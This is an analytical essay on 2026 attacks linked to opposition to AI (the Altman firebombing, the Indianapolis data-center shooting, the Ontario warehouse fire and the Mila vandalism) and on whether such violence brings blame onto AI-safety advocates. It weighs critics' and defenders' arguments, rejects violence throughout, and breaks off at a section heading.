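# How labor-driven anti-AI militancy could affect AI safety advocates

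## Who is involved, and what violence there has been

Some people oppose artificial intelligence (AI) because they fear for their jobs and pay. Others fear that companies will build systems more capable than any person, lose control of them and get everyone killed. Workers' opposition developed in trade unions and workplaces, while the fear of extinction spread from a small circle of researchers, philosophers and donors. The two movements sometimes support the same laws, but they have separate leaders and funding, and different ideas of what has gone wrong.

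In 2026 a handful of people attacked an AI executive, AI offices and a politician who had backed a data center. The attacks gave people who campaign peacefully against the risk of extinction from AI reason to worry that, if anger over work turns violent, the public may blame them or angry workers may see them as enemies. An alliance with unions could then do them more harm than good. How serious this risk is depends on who AI's opponents are and what the attackers so far have wanted.

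### The two kinds of opposition

AI safety advocates are people and groups who campaign, lobby or do research to prevent catastrophic harm from advanced AI. Their central concern is that it could cause human extinction, a danger many of them call existential risk or x-risk. The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, became widely known in 2023 for an open letter that asked laboratories to pause their largest training runs for six months. It now wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at nearly every mental task, until the public wants it and scientists broadly agree that it is safe. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in Berkeley, California, wants an international agreement to halt the race toward superintelligence. PauseAI, a protest group that began in the Netherlands, wants a treaty that stops the training of the most powerful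 models until their developers can show that they are safe. Stop AI, a smaller group in the San Francisco Bay Area, uses nonviolent civil disobedience to press for a permanent ban.

Economic opposition to AI comes from older and much larger organizations. The AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, wants employers to bargain with workers before they bring AI into a workplace. The Teamsters, who represent truck drivers and warehouse staff, want laws that keep a human operator in heavy self-driving trucks. The Writers Guild of America and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, which both struck in 2023 partly over AI, want consent and payment when studios use AI to replace or copy their members' work. These demands mostly concern how AI is used at work, and unions have mostly stayed out of the debate over whether anyone should build more powerful AI at all.

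Organized labor (unions and their federations) represents only some of the people with an economic grievance, meaning anger over lost or threatened work, low pay or unequal gains. About one American employee in ten belongs to a union. A freelance illustrator who has lost clients to an image generator, or a junior programmer who can't find a first job, usually has no union to handle complaints, negotiate, organize a strike or restrain them.

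The most visible fight over AI in American towns is about data centers, and it fits neither movement neatly. Most of the people involved are neighbors worried about water, electricity, noise and pollution. *Critics of AI Aren’t Anti-Tech Extremists* (2026), an opinion piece in the American socialist magazine Jacobin, gives a figure of 1,416 data centers already built or approved in 2025, across forty-five states. It lists the neighbors' complaints beside teachers' doubts about AI in schools and workers' worries about automation, surveillance and job loss, and objects to officials and commentators who label all of these "anti-tech extremism". The objection has merit as a matter of description, because someone who speaks against a rezoning at a council meeting has almost nothing in common with someone who shoots at a councilman, and a count that mixes them will make the violent group look far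 larger than it is.

### What counts as labor militancy

Labor militancy here means threats, sabotage or violence by people angry over jobs, pay or working conditions. It excludes strikes and lawful protest, although newspapers often call a determined strike militant. Even in this narrow sense, the term covers acts by lone workers, acts by union members and violent talk online, which pose very different risks to bystanders.

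Lone workers act without asking any organization. In the clearest case from 2026, prosecutors say a forklift driver set fire to the warehouse where he worked in Ontario, California. No union had the authority to call him off or expel him afterward.

Violence by union members during a labor dispute is different, because a union has officers, funds and a reputation, and any group allied with it would share the embarrassment. None of the 2026 incidents is known to have involved union members acting in a dispute.

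Violent talk online is by far the most common and the hardest to interpret. The Soufan Center (2026), which researches security and extremism, reported in May that direct threats had risen against people seen as driving AI forward and against policymakers and companies involved in new data centers. Its researchers found threats to sabotage data centers most often. They traced the opposition to economic, environmental and quality-of-life concerns and to a broader anger at corporations, so not all of the threats can be attributed to labor. The Counter Extremism Project's *Anti-Tech Extremism and the Data Center Challenge* cautions against reading such posts as plans. It advises analysts to look for a specific target, reconnaissance, capability and movement toward action, since hostility to AI alone is weak evidence of a planned attack.

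The best measurement of the hostility comes from *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which collected 931,640 posts made in 25 Reddit communities from November 2022 to June 2026. It used a language model, checked against human judgments, to label each usable post as toxic or not. In the 21 communities devoted to supporting, opposing or debating AI, 30.0% of posts were toxic, compared with 4.4% in the four general AI communities.

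The gap is large, but "toxic" in this study means rude or disrespectful enough to drive people out of a discussion, not threatening. There was hostility on both sides, and two thirds of the toxic posts in pro-AI communities attacked AI's critics. Zhang and colleagues also found 3,312 mentions of actions against AI. In the communities devoted to the dispute, most of these actions were digital, above all image cloaking, in which artists alter a picture slightly so that a model learns the wrong thing from it. Within a given community, people who posted about such actions were less likely than other members to post toxic content. This is some evidence that the angriest posters are not the most likely to act, though we can learn little about firebombing from a study of data poisoning and image cloaking.

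### Sorting the motives

Mauro Lubrano, who teaches international relations at the University of Bath, has studied violence against technology across several decades and ideologies. In *A Silent Escalation* (2026), he attributes this violence to a belief that technology threatens people's material, ontological and existential security.

A material grievance is about livelihood, such as lost work, exploitation or a widening gap between owners and everyone else. An ontological grievance is about what it means to be a person, including lost meaning, identity and control over one's own life. An illustrator who earns as much as ever but feels that machine imitation has taken the meaning out of the craft has an ontological grievance but not a material one. An existential grievance is the conviction that technology threatens humanity, nature or civilization as a whole.

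Economic grievance therefore falls under the material heading and extinction risk under the existential one, but the fit is loose. Lubrano's existential category also includes radical ecologists who believe that industry is killing the living world and who may never have thought about runaway AI. The scheme describes extremists whose final aim is to eradicate technology, which neither the AFL-CIO nor the Future of Life Institute wants. AI also affects all three kinds of security at once, as Lubrano points out, so one attacker may hold several grievances. The scheme can help identify what a particular person was angry about, but not how many such people there are.

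Lubrano also separates attacks on people from attacks on infrastructure. Attackers target a chief executive or a researcher because the person represents the technology and the attack will draw attention. They target power lines and data centers hoping to disable the system itself. Both kinds of attack occurred in 2026.

### The incidents of 2026

Shortly before one in the morning on 6 April, someone fired 13 shots at the front door of Ron Gibson, a member of the Indianapolis City Council, while he and his eight-year-old son were asleep. The attacker left a note that read "No data centers". Nobody was hurt, but bullets came through the door and landed steps from the table where the boy plays, Wu reported in the Washington Post (*Shots fired at home of Indiana politician*). Gibson had publicly supported a data center in his district, and the city's development commission had approved the rezoning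 for it five days before the shooting.

Residents of Martindale-Brightwood, a historically Black neighborhood that had already lived with industrial pollution, including from a lead facility, had protested against the project for months. Jobs came up in the dispute as the developer's argument for the building. Police called the shooting an "isolated, targeted incident", and the FBI joined the investigation. The Brazilian magazine Exame (2026) reported on 24 October that police had made no arrest, in an article on a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. So the note is the only public evidence of motive, and it points to the data center but nothing more specific.

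**San Francisco, 10 April.** Four days later someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the home of Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. It set the entrance gate on fire, but Altman was unharmed. Prosecutors accuse Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, and say he went on to OpenAI's headquarters and told the guards he wanted to burn the building down and kill everyone inside. According to Exame, he was carrying kerosene and hit the glass doors with a chair. He also had a document of his own, titled *Your Last Warning*, that called for the killing of AI chief executives and investors and listed names and addresses.

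Judging by his writings, he was motivated by fear of what advanced AI would do to humanity, which is an existential grievance in Lubrano's terms. *Anxiety, resentment around AI spur violence against tech’s figureheads*, an Agence France-Presse (AFP) report in The Straits Times, includes a remark by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who writes critically about AI alarm, that he was radicalized by talk of extinction, not by concerns about jobs or the environment. Critics of the safety movement soon blamed its rhetoric for the attack. In the same report, Stop AI said its only contact with him came when he asked on its Discord chat server whether he could discuss violence against the founders of AI companies. The group said moderators told him that this would get him banned, and he never came back.

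His state of mind makes his motive harder to interpret. At a hearing on 8 July, his lawyer said he had been suffering from acute psychosis at the time, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). The court heard that his diagnosis would qualify him for diversion, which lets some defendants get treatment instead of being prosecuted, but the defense was not asking for it at that stage. He has pleaded not guilty to federal explosives charges and to state charges that include two counts of attempted murder. The judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August. In October, Exame reported the pleas but no verdict.

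It is also unclear whether he acted alone. Maxwell (2026), in *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*, reported in June that investigators were trying to identify a young woman who had called his hotel two days before the attack to ask for a late checkout. The call is thin evidence of a conspiracy, but it is a reason not to assume he was a lone attacker.

The gunfire at Altman's San Francisco home on 12 April, two days after the firebombing, is a weaker case of anti-AI violence. According to Exame, the CSIS study treats the Gibson shooting and the firebombing as the two April attacks, and there is no basis for adding the gunfire without a proven motive.

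The warehouse fire in Ontario, California, is the year's one major incident that began with a grievance about work. It gutted a 1.2-million-square-foot building that held paper goods for Kimberly-Clark. Prosecutors put the loss at about $500 million in products and hundreds of millions more in damage to the building. They accuse Chamel Abdulkarim, a 30-year-old forklift driver, of setting the fire, and he appears to have filmed himself lighting the stock. "All you had to do is pay us enough to live," he says in one video, according to the Los Angeles Times' *He calls himself California's Luigi Mangione*. Prosecutors say he also texted a co-worker demanding more of the value that workers bring and saying he hadn't seen the shareholders picking up a shift.

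The fire forced eighteen workers to leave the building, and no injuries were reported. The defendant's lawyers argue that his target was corporate profit and that the only harm was financial. Prosecutors say he knew people were inside. A judge sided with the prosecution and refused bail, saying that a fire of that size could obviously have hurt someone. As of early September, an appeal court had not yet ruled on his detention. He has pleaded not guilty.

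Abdulkarim's grievance was purely material by Lubrano's scheme. He complained of low pay and the cost of living, had debts, and had earlier sued another employer over breaks and wages. If the charges are true, this is labor militancy in the full sense, but it did not involve AI. There are no reports that a robot or program had taken, or was about to take, his job.

In mid-September, about ten people smashed windows and sprayed graffiti on a Montreal building that belongs to Mila, Quebec's artificial intelligence institute. Vandals also hit the premises of a second, unnamed AI company nearby. One slogan read "burn the data centers". *Protestors Ransack AI Lab* (Wilkins, 2026), which draws on Canadian broadcasters, describes damage to windows and walls, less than its headline suggests, and mentions no injuries. Police questioned a 25-year-old woman found near the scene and released her without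 conditions.

Nothing in the reports suggests that lost jobs were the motive. Mila was an odd target in one respect, because its founder, Yoshua Bengio, is among the best-known scientists warning that AI could cause human extinction. It is unclear whether the vandals knew this or would have cared.

AI was among the motives in several other incidents. The US Department of Justice listed opposition to AI data centers as one motive for a foiled plan to attack a June sports event at the White House, according to The National (2026). Two self-described ecofascists carried out a deadly attack on a mosque in San Diego, and their manifesto also objected to AI-generated content. The detail about AI comes from tportal's *Mislili su da znaju sve opasnosti AI-a*, a Croatian summary of a Guardian report, and the summary is imprecise about other details. The choice of a mosque suggests that AI was a side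 issue.

Lubrano describes several cases in Europe. Police in Rome arrested someone over alleged terrorist plans in the manner of Ted Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", who waged a one-man war on technology in the United States from 1978 to 1996. Lubrano also describes suspected anarchist sabotage of electrical facilities near Bourges in France, and the burning of power cables in Berlin, which left thousands of people without electricity. These cases belong to a tradition of anti-technology sabotage that is older than today's AI companies.

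### No campaign, and no known attack over a job lost to AI

The CSIS researchers asked whether the April attacks were the start of something organized. They define terrorism as violence by non-state actors who intend to kill and to advance a political aim by intimidating or coercing a wider public, and they judge that the Gibson shooting and the firebombing both fit, although neither killed anyone. They found no link between the attackers, no organization directing them, and no sign that the attackers had inspired one another. According to Exame, they conclude that terrorism against AI is possible, but that the known cases do not amount to a wave.

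The finding covers only coordination, and people can follow the same example without coordinating. Months before the firebombing, Moreno-Gama had reportedly spoken in a podcast interview of "Luigi'ing" chief executives, a reference to Luigi Mangione, who killed the head of the insurer UnitedHealthcare in 2024. Abdulkarim compared himself to Mangione in several calls and texts. Moreno-Gama feared human extinction and Abdulkarim was angry about his wages, but both seem to have had Mangione in mind, whose attack had nothing to do with AI or warehouse pay. TikTok commenters who excused the April attacks also made the comparison to Mangione.

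CSIS also says its assessment would change if there were signs of coordination, attackers copying one another's methods, open support for violence in extremist communities, or a spreading belief that protest and elections cannot slow the technology. Its historical examples are mixed. The Luddites, English textile workers of the nineteenth century, broke machines over employment and pay, while the Cold War movement against nuclear power and weapons stayed mostly peaceful, despite some destruction of property.

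No documented attack of 2026 on an AI company, an AI researcher or a data center is known to have been carried out by someone who lost work to AI. But nobody has identified the person who shot at Gibson's door or the vandals in Montreal. Lubrano also notes that no comprehensive database of anti-technology attacks exists and that officials and scholars have often misclassified such attacks, so a small act of sabotage by a laid-off worker could easily have passed as ordinary vandalism. No case with a known suspect was about both AI and work. Moreno-Gama's was about AI, and Abdulkarim's was about work. Any account of how labor militancy against AI would affect safety advocates is therefore partly a forecast.

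The best-known study of job loss linked to AI, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), found a 13% relative decline in employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. Employment among more experienced workers in the same occupations held steady or grew.

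## The view that safety advocates will be blamed for violence by others

No known attack on an AI company has come from someone who lost work to AI, so the best guide to how blame would spread is the April firebombing of Sam Altman's home. The suspect wrote about human extinction, and within two days people in government and the technology industry were blaming AI safety advocates. Some argue that the advocates deserve the blame, because a person who believes AI will kill everyone has a reason to stop it by any means. Advocates also expect blame, but they fear blame spillover, which falls on people who neither carried out an attack nor called for one.

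### The case that the blame is deserved

Jordan Schachtel makes the critics' argument most fully in The Dossier essay *AI Doomers Built a Radical Ideology*. "Doomers" is a mocking name for people who expect advanced AI to destroy humanity. Schachtel stresses that they claim AI may end the species, not merely disrupt the economy. He says most of them openly hold a utilitarian ethic, which judges acts by their consequences, and argues that under such an ethic a larger harm justifies a more extreme response. In his view, advocates may prefer petitions, but once the petitions fail and the companies keep building, the same reasoning makes patience look like a moral failure. He accepts that the advocates' condemnations of the firebombing seem sincere, but objects that they don't tell followers what to do if democracy proves too slow, so nothing in the ideology limits how far followers may go.

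Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, more bluntly called the attack the "logical outcome" of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, according to *Why Altman (and AI) is under attack* (Wright, 2026).

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, the critic of AI alarm who traced the suspect's radicalization to talk of extinction, told Goldman (2026), in *Pause AI and Stop AI*, that apocalyptic rhetoric can radicalize young, anxious followers who are looking for purpose, even if nobody calls for violence. Her argument is psychological and doesn't depend on whether extinction talk logically justifies violence. Dean Ball, who advised the Trump administration on AI policy, wrote that the rhetoric of people who want to pause or stop AI "is out of control" and had always had the potential to cause violence, as *'Existential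 risk': AI Panic Getting Out of Hand* (2026) reported. He also thought their leaders' condemnations of violence read like the disclaimer "this is not financial advice", according to The AI Daily Brief's *AI Populism Turns Violent* (2026).

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen went furthest. According to the newsletter's paraphrase, he said that people who preach an apocalypse cult are morally and legally responsible for their followers' violence. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, connected the attack to the doomers' "very, very negative and dark view of humanity" and said that spreading such ideas has consequences. Speakers could address Lehane's complaint, which is about tone, by choosing their words better, but Andreessen's position would expose them to lawsuits or prosecution for a stranger's actions.

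### How far the reply answers the critics

Soares replied that high stakes don't turn bad strategies into good ones. This exposes the weak step in Schachtel's argument, since enormous harm can justify extreme acts only if those acts would make the harm less likely. *Rejecting Violence as an AI Safety Strategy*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that violence would make the harm more likely. AI researchers work on several continents, so attacks on a few would push talent and money to safer places. Governments would start to treat AI safety as a security threat and decide policy in secret, while frightened developers might rush their work. The essay adds that even a rise in the chance of extinction from 98% to 99% would be a catastrophic loss, so someone close to despair still has a great deal to lose. A utilitarian who accepts these claims has strong reason to oppose violence.

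The reply is incomplete, however, because thinking violence ineffective is different from not wanting it, as a supporter of faster AI development who posts as XLR8Harder pointed out. The LessWrong essay would do little to dissuade someone who became convinced that sabotage would work. One commenter there asked why the essay assumed that attackers would target researchers instead of chip factories and computing clusters.

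Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, says in *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable* that violence would be immoral even if it were effective. He thinks people dwell on its ineffectiveness because that is the less obvious half of the case against it. On this view, advocates should keep to lawful means even if they may lose, which answers Schachtel's question about what they should do if democracy proves too slow.

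Critics who hold that a grave enough warning licenses violence also have to explain why only some warnings count. AI executives have also described mass destruction and mass unemployment as possible outcomes. X users reminded Krishnan of this, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash*. Gizmodo described the executives' early warnings as partly a sales tactic. After the firebombing, Altman wrote that fear and anxiety about AI are justified.

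None of this refutes Weiss-Blatt's argument, because even an honest, carefully worded warning can push an unstable person toward violence. Robert Wright says in his newsletter that speakers aren't morally responsible for acts they never advocated, but that it is fair to ask whether some kinds of speech make such acts more likely.

Agustín Covarrubias co-directs Kairos, a nonprofit that encourages people to work on risks from advanced AI. He said the safety community was not to blame, but that people can misread arguments about such high stakes as a justification for extreme action. Mowshowitz wants advocates to stop calling AI developers murderers and to stop saying that the companies brought violence on themselves, even if they believe these things.

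Wright adds that anyone looking for causes should also look at the industry. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, gave $50 million to Leading the Future, a political fund that fights AI regulation. Wright sees no reason to think the attacker was influenced more by Yudkowsky's arguments than by the impression that rich people were shutting those arguments out of politics. Both explanations are based on the case of one man, whose lawyer says he was in a mental health crisis at the time. Mowshowitz notes that we don't know how much PauseAI's rhetoric influenced him and how much he sought out the group because he was already afraid.

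### What happened to PauseAI and Stop AI

PauseAI says the suspect, Daniel Moreno-Gama, joined its open Discord server about two years before the attack and posted 34 messages, none of which explicitly called for violence. The most quoted, from 3 December 2025, read, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." A moderator replied that the group banned people who advocated violence, according to The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home* (2026). PauseAI says he had no other involvement. It banned his account after the attack. A moderator began deleting his messages, as the group does with any ban, but stopped on realizing that investigators might need them.

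Stop AI says its one exchange with him, over whether he could discuss violence on its forum, took place several months before the firebombing.

Both groups condemned the attack and stressed their nonviolence. PauseAI also argued that people with legitimate fears are more likely to act alone if they have no peaceful outlet. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, made a similar argument and said some members were anxious about being linked to the attack. Mowshowitz disliked how PauseAI presented itself as the peaceful path, because he thought this could inflame the situation for little benefit.

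The statements didn't protect them from blame. Garry Tan, who runs the startup investor Y Combinator, called the suspect a "PauseAI member" in *From AI Doomerism to Molotov Cocktail*. Holly Elmore leads PauseAI US, a separate organization that didn't run the server. She was on her way to Washington for a demonstration and meetings with members of Congress when the attack happened. When she landed, she faced questions about a man who, as far as she knew, had had little to do with her group. She told Goldman that the group was being "really smeared".

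Most of the recorded blame came from investors, a White House adviser, an OpenAI executive and longtime critics of the safety movement. The general public may have seen things differently. The AI Daily Brief quotes an Instagram comment, "I hope that Molotov is okay", that drew 4,631 likes. The News International's *Sam Altman recent attack raises fresh concerns about dark turn*, a minor source, reports that admirers on X and Reddit called the attacker a hero and cited fears that AI would destroy the economy. These people excused the attacker and seem to have had no interest in blaming PauseAI. Neither their comments nor the investors' posts are a reliable measure of public opinion.

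The News International reports that some of OpenAI's own technical staff, including people who work on alignment (making AI systems do what their developers intend), publicly disagreed with Lehane. One of them, identified only as Wolfe, called the violence terrible and unjustified and acknowledged that a few bad actors may have encouraged it. But Wolfe objected to lumping all AI critics together as "doomers" and implying that they shouldn't voice their concerns.

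### The Kirchner episode

The critics have a better case in Sam Kirchner, because he was an insider. Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter founded Stop AI in 2024, after Elmore expelled them from PauseAI for wanting to commit illegal civil disobedience. In November 2025 Kirchner assaulted a fellow Stop AI member who had refused him access to the group's funds. RealClearMarkets' *From Discord to Molotov Cocktails* (2026) repeats The Atlantic's report that he said beforehand, "The nonviolence ship has sailed for me."

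Stop AI expelled him, told the police it was worried about AI developers' safety, and warned the companies. On 21 November he disappeared, leaving his home in West Oakland unlocked. Callers told police he had threatened to go to OpenAI's offices and murder people, and the company locked down its San Francisco offices. He was due in court that day over a blockade of OpenAI's doors, and a judge issued a warrant for his arrest. He was still missing in April 2026, and he is not known to have carried out any attack.

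Weiss-Blatt collected his earlier statements in Techdirt's *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric*. In a 2024 podcast he said that activists' criminal records don't matter if everyone is going to die soon. That comes close to the reasoning Schachtel warns about, in which the expected catastrophe makes the ordinary consequences of breaking the law unimportant. She also quotes a September 2024 post in which Reichstadter wrote that if people treated AI developers with precaution proportionate to the danger, "many would have a bullet put through their head".

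Stop AI can fairly be criticized for keeping leaders who talked like this, although it says it removed both men in 2025. But the people who called the police on Kirchner, their own co-founder, also believed that AI threatened everyone's life. That shared belief can't by itself explain why he turned violent, and the trigger seems to have been a quarrel over money.

### What advocates fear

The LessWrong essay against violence also predicts that a single attack would probably brand everyone in the safety movement as an extremist and let opponents dismiss the movement's arguments unread. According to the essay, politicians would cancel meetings, payment companies and web hosts might drop safety organizations, and AI laboratories would shut out anyone sympathetic to safety concerns, including the employees best placed to notice danger. The essay also warns of staged attacks, since a movement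 already associated with violence would struggle to prove its innocence. David Krueger, an AI researcher who campaigns to reduce AI risk, wrote after the firebombing that terrorism against AI would discredit the movement and justify crackdowns on dissent.

The essay cites no cases to support these predictions. The first partly came true in April. According to a PauseAI statement quoted by The Verge, commentators used the attack to portray the safety movement as dangerous or extremist. Evidence that the worse predictions have come true is harder to find. Elmore complained about having to answer for the attack, but she didn't tell Goldman that any member of Congress had canceled.

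One commenter on the essay doubted that the stigma would spread far, because attackers would probably form a separate faction and because, in the commenter's view, radical environmental groups had done little damage to mainstream climate activism. The essay also assumes that the attacker acts in the name of AI safety, a cause that someone who firebombed a laboratory over a layoff would not represent.

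### Whether blame would spread after an attack over jobs

The argument that safety advocates are to blame for violence mostly fails, by its proponents' own reasoning, when the attacker is motivated by job loss. Schachtel's argument depends on advocates saying that everyone will die, which he contrasts with saying that AI is economically disruptive. Weiss-Blatt blames talk of extinction for the Altman attack and specifically excludes worries about employment. Someone who has lost a career to software can be furious without believing that AI will cause extinction. Advocates could still deserve blame if they had encouraged the attacker, but for that encouragement, not for warning of extinction.

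People can blame safety advocates for an attack without having an argument that the advocates are responsible. In the Altman case, blame spread because the attacker and the advocates seemed to have things in common, and some of those apparent links would remain if the attacker were a laid-off worker.

The link most likely to remain between safety advocates and violence by others is a shared target. The group Stop AI protests at OpenAI's headquarters, and an angry former illustrator might attack the same building. Until the motive was known, the target would be the main clue for anyone reporting the attack.

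At least one writer has already linked AI doomers to a shooting that may have had nothing to do with AI. Schachtel opened his essay on doomer violence with the shots fired near Altman's home on 12 April, which he counted as a second attack. OpenAI's spokesperson told Fox News that the incident had no connection to Altman, and police booked the two suspects for negligent discharge of a firearm. Journalists also group incidents by target. *After attacks on Sam Altman's home, experts see parallels* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) puts the firebombing, the Indianapolis data-center shooting and fear of layoffs into one anti-AI pattern. But a worker may well attack an employer instead of an AI company, as the forklift driver accused of the Ontario warehouse fire allegedly did, and that attack would not share a target with the others.

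Shared slogans are a weaker link between safety advocates and labor protesters. "Stop AI" suits a picket line as well as an extinction protest, and PauseAI also warns about job displacement, according to Zeta Luiss' *The growing fear of superhuman AI*. Luccioni and LaCroix (2026), in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?*, argue that "AI" doesn't refer to any single clear thing, so people protesting quite different things seem to share an enemy. They describe posters at anti-AI protests that show killer robots, surveillance cameras and figures on chatbots' water use.

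An attacker who wrote "AI took my job" would be repeating the industry's forecasts as much as the safety movement's. An article in Fortune (2026) set Lehane's complaint about irresponsible talk beside industry figures' predictions of upheaval at work, and partly attributed the backlash to those predictions. Critics who blamed whoever had frightened the attacker would have to blame the chief executives first.

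A safety group could be linked to an attacker by chance, because anyone can join an open Discord server, and one that discusses job losses will attract people who have lost jobs. If an attacker had posted there, headlines would probably mention the group whatever his motive, since Tan called Moreno-Gama a member on the basis of only 34 messages. If the attacker had instead spent his time in a forum for freelance artists or truck drivers, reporters would find nothing linking him to the group. The risk therefore grows with the size of the group's public forums and has little to do with what the group believes about extinction.

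The remaining links are shared allies and the industry's own interests. Shared allies played no part in the Altman case, because the suspect had no union or labor group behind him. After a labor attack, this link could matter more than any other. If a safety group had signed a statement with the attacker's union or appeared at its rally, critics could cite that documented tie to his side of the dispute without mentioning extinction. Few such ties exist now. *Is AI's brave new world unsafe for workers and humanity?*, in the left-wing newspaper People's World, treats workers' worries and the fear of losing control of AI as one story and quotes Elmore, but appearing in the same article is a much weaker tie than belonging to a coalition.

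The industry would gain from treating all its opponents as one movement, because a violent act by any of them would then count against everyone who wants AI regulated. It would have this incentive whatever the attacker's motive. But companies also need workers' goodwill. In January, Lehane published an "AI populist" agenda that promised benefits for working people, according to Transformer's *The “guerilla warrior” who taught OpenAI to fight*. In May he told Axios, in *Reimagining government + business + AI* (2026), that bad politics could crush AI companies if they didn't share the wealth they create, much as Alaska shares its oil revenue with residents. That was far more conciliatory than what he had said about doomers a month earlier.

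After a labor attack, companies might treat workers and safety advocates differently, offering money to workers and criticizing advocates. Advocates could still be blamed for the attack, because laid-off workers are numerous, sympathetic and able to vote, while safety groups are small and already known for predicting the apocalypse. An executive who didn't want to criticize workers after one of them threw a firebomb could instead say that doomers had spent years stoking fear of AI. Nobody is known to have made that argument about a labor attack yet, but Lehane and Krishnan have already used much of the same language.

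## The view that blame follows the attacker's motive

Critics who blamed AI safety advocates for the firebombing of Sam Altman's home could quote the suspect's writings about extinction. They would have much less to quote if a worker attacked a company over a lost job or low pay. Reporters and politicians would start with the worker's grievance, and would probably look at an employer, an AI company or a union before PauseAI. If blame works this way, safety advocates have little to fear from labor militancy as long as they don't encourage it.

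### The industry's own forecasts

AI companies are the most likely to be blamed, because their leaders have spent years telling people that AI will take their jobs. The Week's *AI* quotes Martin Baccardax of Barron's, who cited the industry's warning that AI will eliminate half of white-collar jobs in five years as one reason nobody should be surprised that the backlash had turned violent.

American companies cited AI in more than 55,000 layoffs in 2025, over twelve times the number two years earlier, according to *Online response to the attack on Sam Altman’s house* (Roytburg, 2026). When Jack Dorsey cut nearly half the staff of his company, Block, in February and hinted that AI was the reason, its shares rose as much as 25% the next day. A Morgan Stanley economist said in April that AI was not yet affecting the economy as a whole, so some of these companies may have used it as an excuse.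 A person who lost a job that way would still have AI to blame, because the employer gave it as the reason.

The forecasts also reach people with good reason to take them seriously. Among Americans earning under $50,000 a year, 56% fear that AI will replace jobs their families depend on, according to IntelligentHQ's *The Violent AI Backlash* (2026).

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, conceded on a podcast in August that AI builders had spent years discussing extinction and disappearing jobs and had "not as a field done a very good job" of explaining the benefits, according to Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Says AI Industry Has Failed To Explain Its Benefits*. Many listeners took this as a criticism of Anthropic, whose chief executive, Dario Amodei, has repeatedly warned of large job losses. After a worker's attack, anyone who wanted to hold the industry responsible could quote Altman's remark.

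Several researchers go further and argue that such talk helps to cause violence. Experts told The National that describing AI as inevitable and disruptive can make people feel desperate (Combs 2026, *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say*). Someone who believes that AI will take their job whatever anyone does has little reason to bother with a petition or a vote. Researchers quoted in elDiarioAR's *El avance sin control de la IA dispara el extremismo antitecnológico*, a Spanish version of a Guardian report, add that people resent a change imposed on the whole of society by companies that nobody holds to account. *Accountability crisis*, an opinion piece in DT Next, gives two examples of this lack of accountability. No regulator can recall a harmful software update, and customers can't easily boycott cloud services or email.

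In *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence* (2026), Jordyn Abrams, who studies extremism at George Washington University, argues that people who expect an apocalypse tolerate more risk, which makes them readier to support or commit extreme acts. She says industry leaders are foremost in spreading this expectation, and cites Altman, Elon Musk, Peter Thiel and Anthropic. Her examples, however, concern the end of the world rather than job losses. A reader who accepts her argument about Musk also has to accept it about Eliezer Yudkowsky.

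The claim that job forecasts provoke violence is a reasonable expert judgment, but no confirmed case supports it. The forklift driver accused of the Ontario warehouse fire complained about his pay, and he did not mention any executive's prediction in the messages and videos prosecutors have described.

### Merchant's reading of the April attacks

Brian Merchant, a technology journalist, has made the fullest case for blaming the industry. He wrote *Blood in the Machine*, a book about the Luddites, and has interviewed hundreds of workers whose jobs AI has disrupted. In the Carnegie Endowment podcast *A Luddite's Guide to the AI Economy* (Bateman and Merchant, 2026), he describes AI as the latest technology that bosses use as leverage over workers. Days after the firebombing, he published *Why the AI backlash has turned violent*, in which he holds the industry responsible on two grounds.

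One is the executives' talk of extinction. Merchant argues that if you believe what they have said for a decade, using force to stop them "would be a rational action". In a passage reprinted in Naked Capitalism's *Coffee Break* (2026), he writes that the executives should therefore "own this outcome" and stop blaming Yudkowsky, safety researchers and worried activists for taking them literally. He adds that investors also took them literally, which is why the executives' companies are worth so much.

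His other argument is economic. He lists inequality, layoffs at Amazon, Block, Duolingo and Meta, art generators trained on work taken without consent, and data centers that raise electricity bills and bring few jobs. "That's the anger fueling the anti-AI violence," he concludes (quoted in Freethought Blogs, *It’s going to get ugly on the AI front*, 2026).

Merchant's essay supports the view that blame follows motive, because he cleared safety advocates of blame even though the suspect had written about extinction. He would presumably clear them faster if an attacker had written about a layoff. He did not clear them out of sympathy for their cause, since in September he complained in *The AI extinction narrative is winning out* (Merchant, 2026) that the extinction story was leaving Anthropic and OpenAI "poised for maximal profit". The blogger at Freethought Blogs thinks anyone who cites Yudkowsky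 is deranged, but agreed with Merchant that the people who hyped AI were suffering the consequences of their own actions. A commenter there called Yudkowsky a reckless catastrophist who was "definitely low on the blame chain" compared with investors and with chief executives looking for an excuse to lay people off.

Merchant's economic explanation of what happened in April goes well beyond the evidence. He acknowledges that little is known about the motives of the Indianapolis shooter or of the two people arrested after the gunfire near Altman's home. The one attacker whose motive was known had written about extinction, not wages. Merchant's argument about extinction has the same gap that weakened Jordan Schachtel's case against the "doomers", because force is a rational response to a catastrophe only if it would make the catastrophe less likely. If that gap helps to clear PauseAI of blame,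 it also helps to clear the executives.

### Politicians, unions and online admirers

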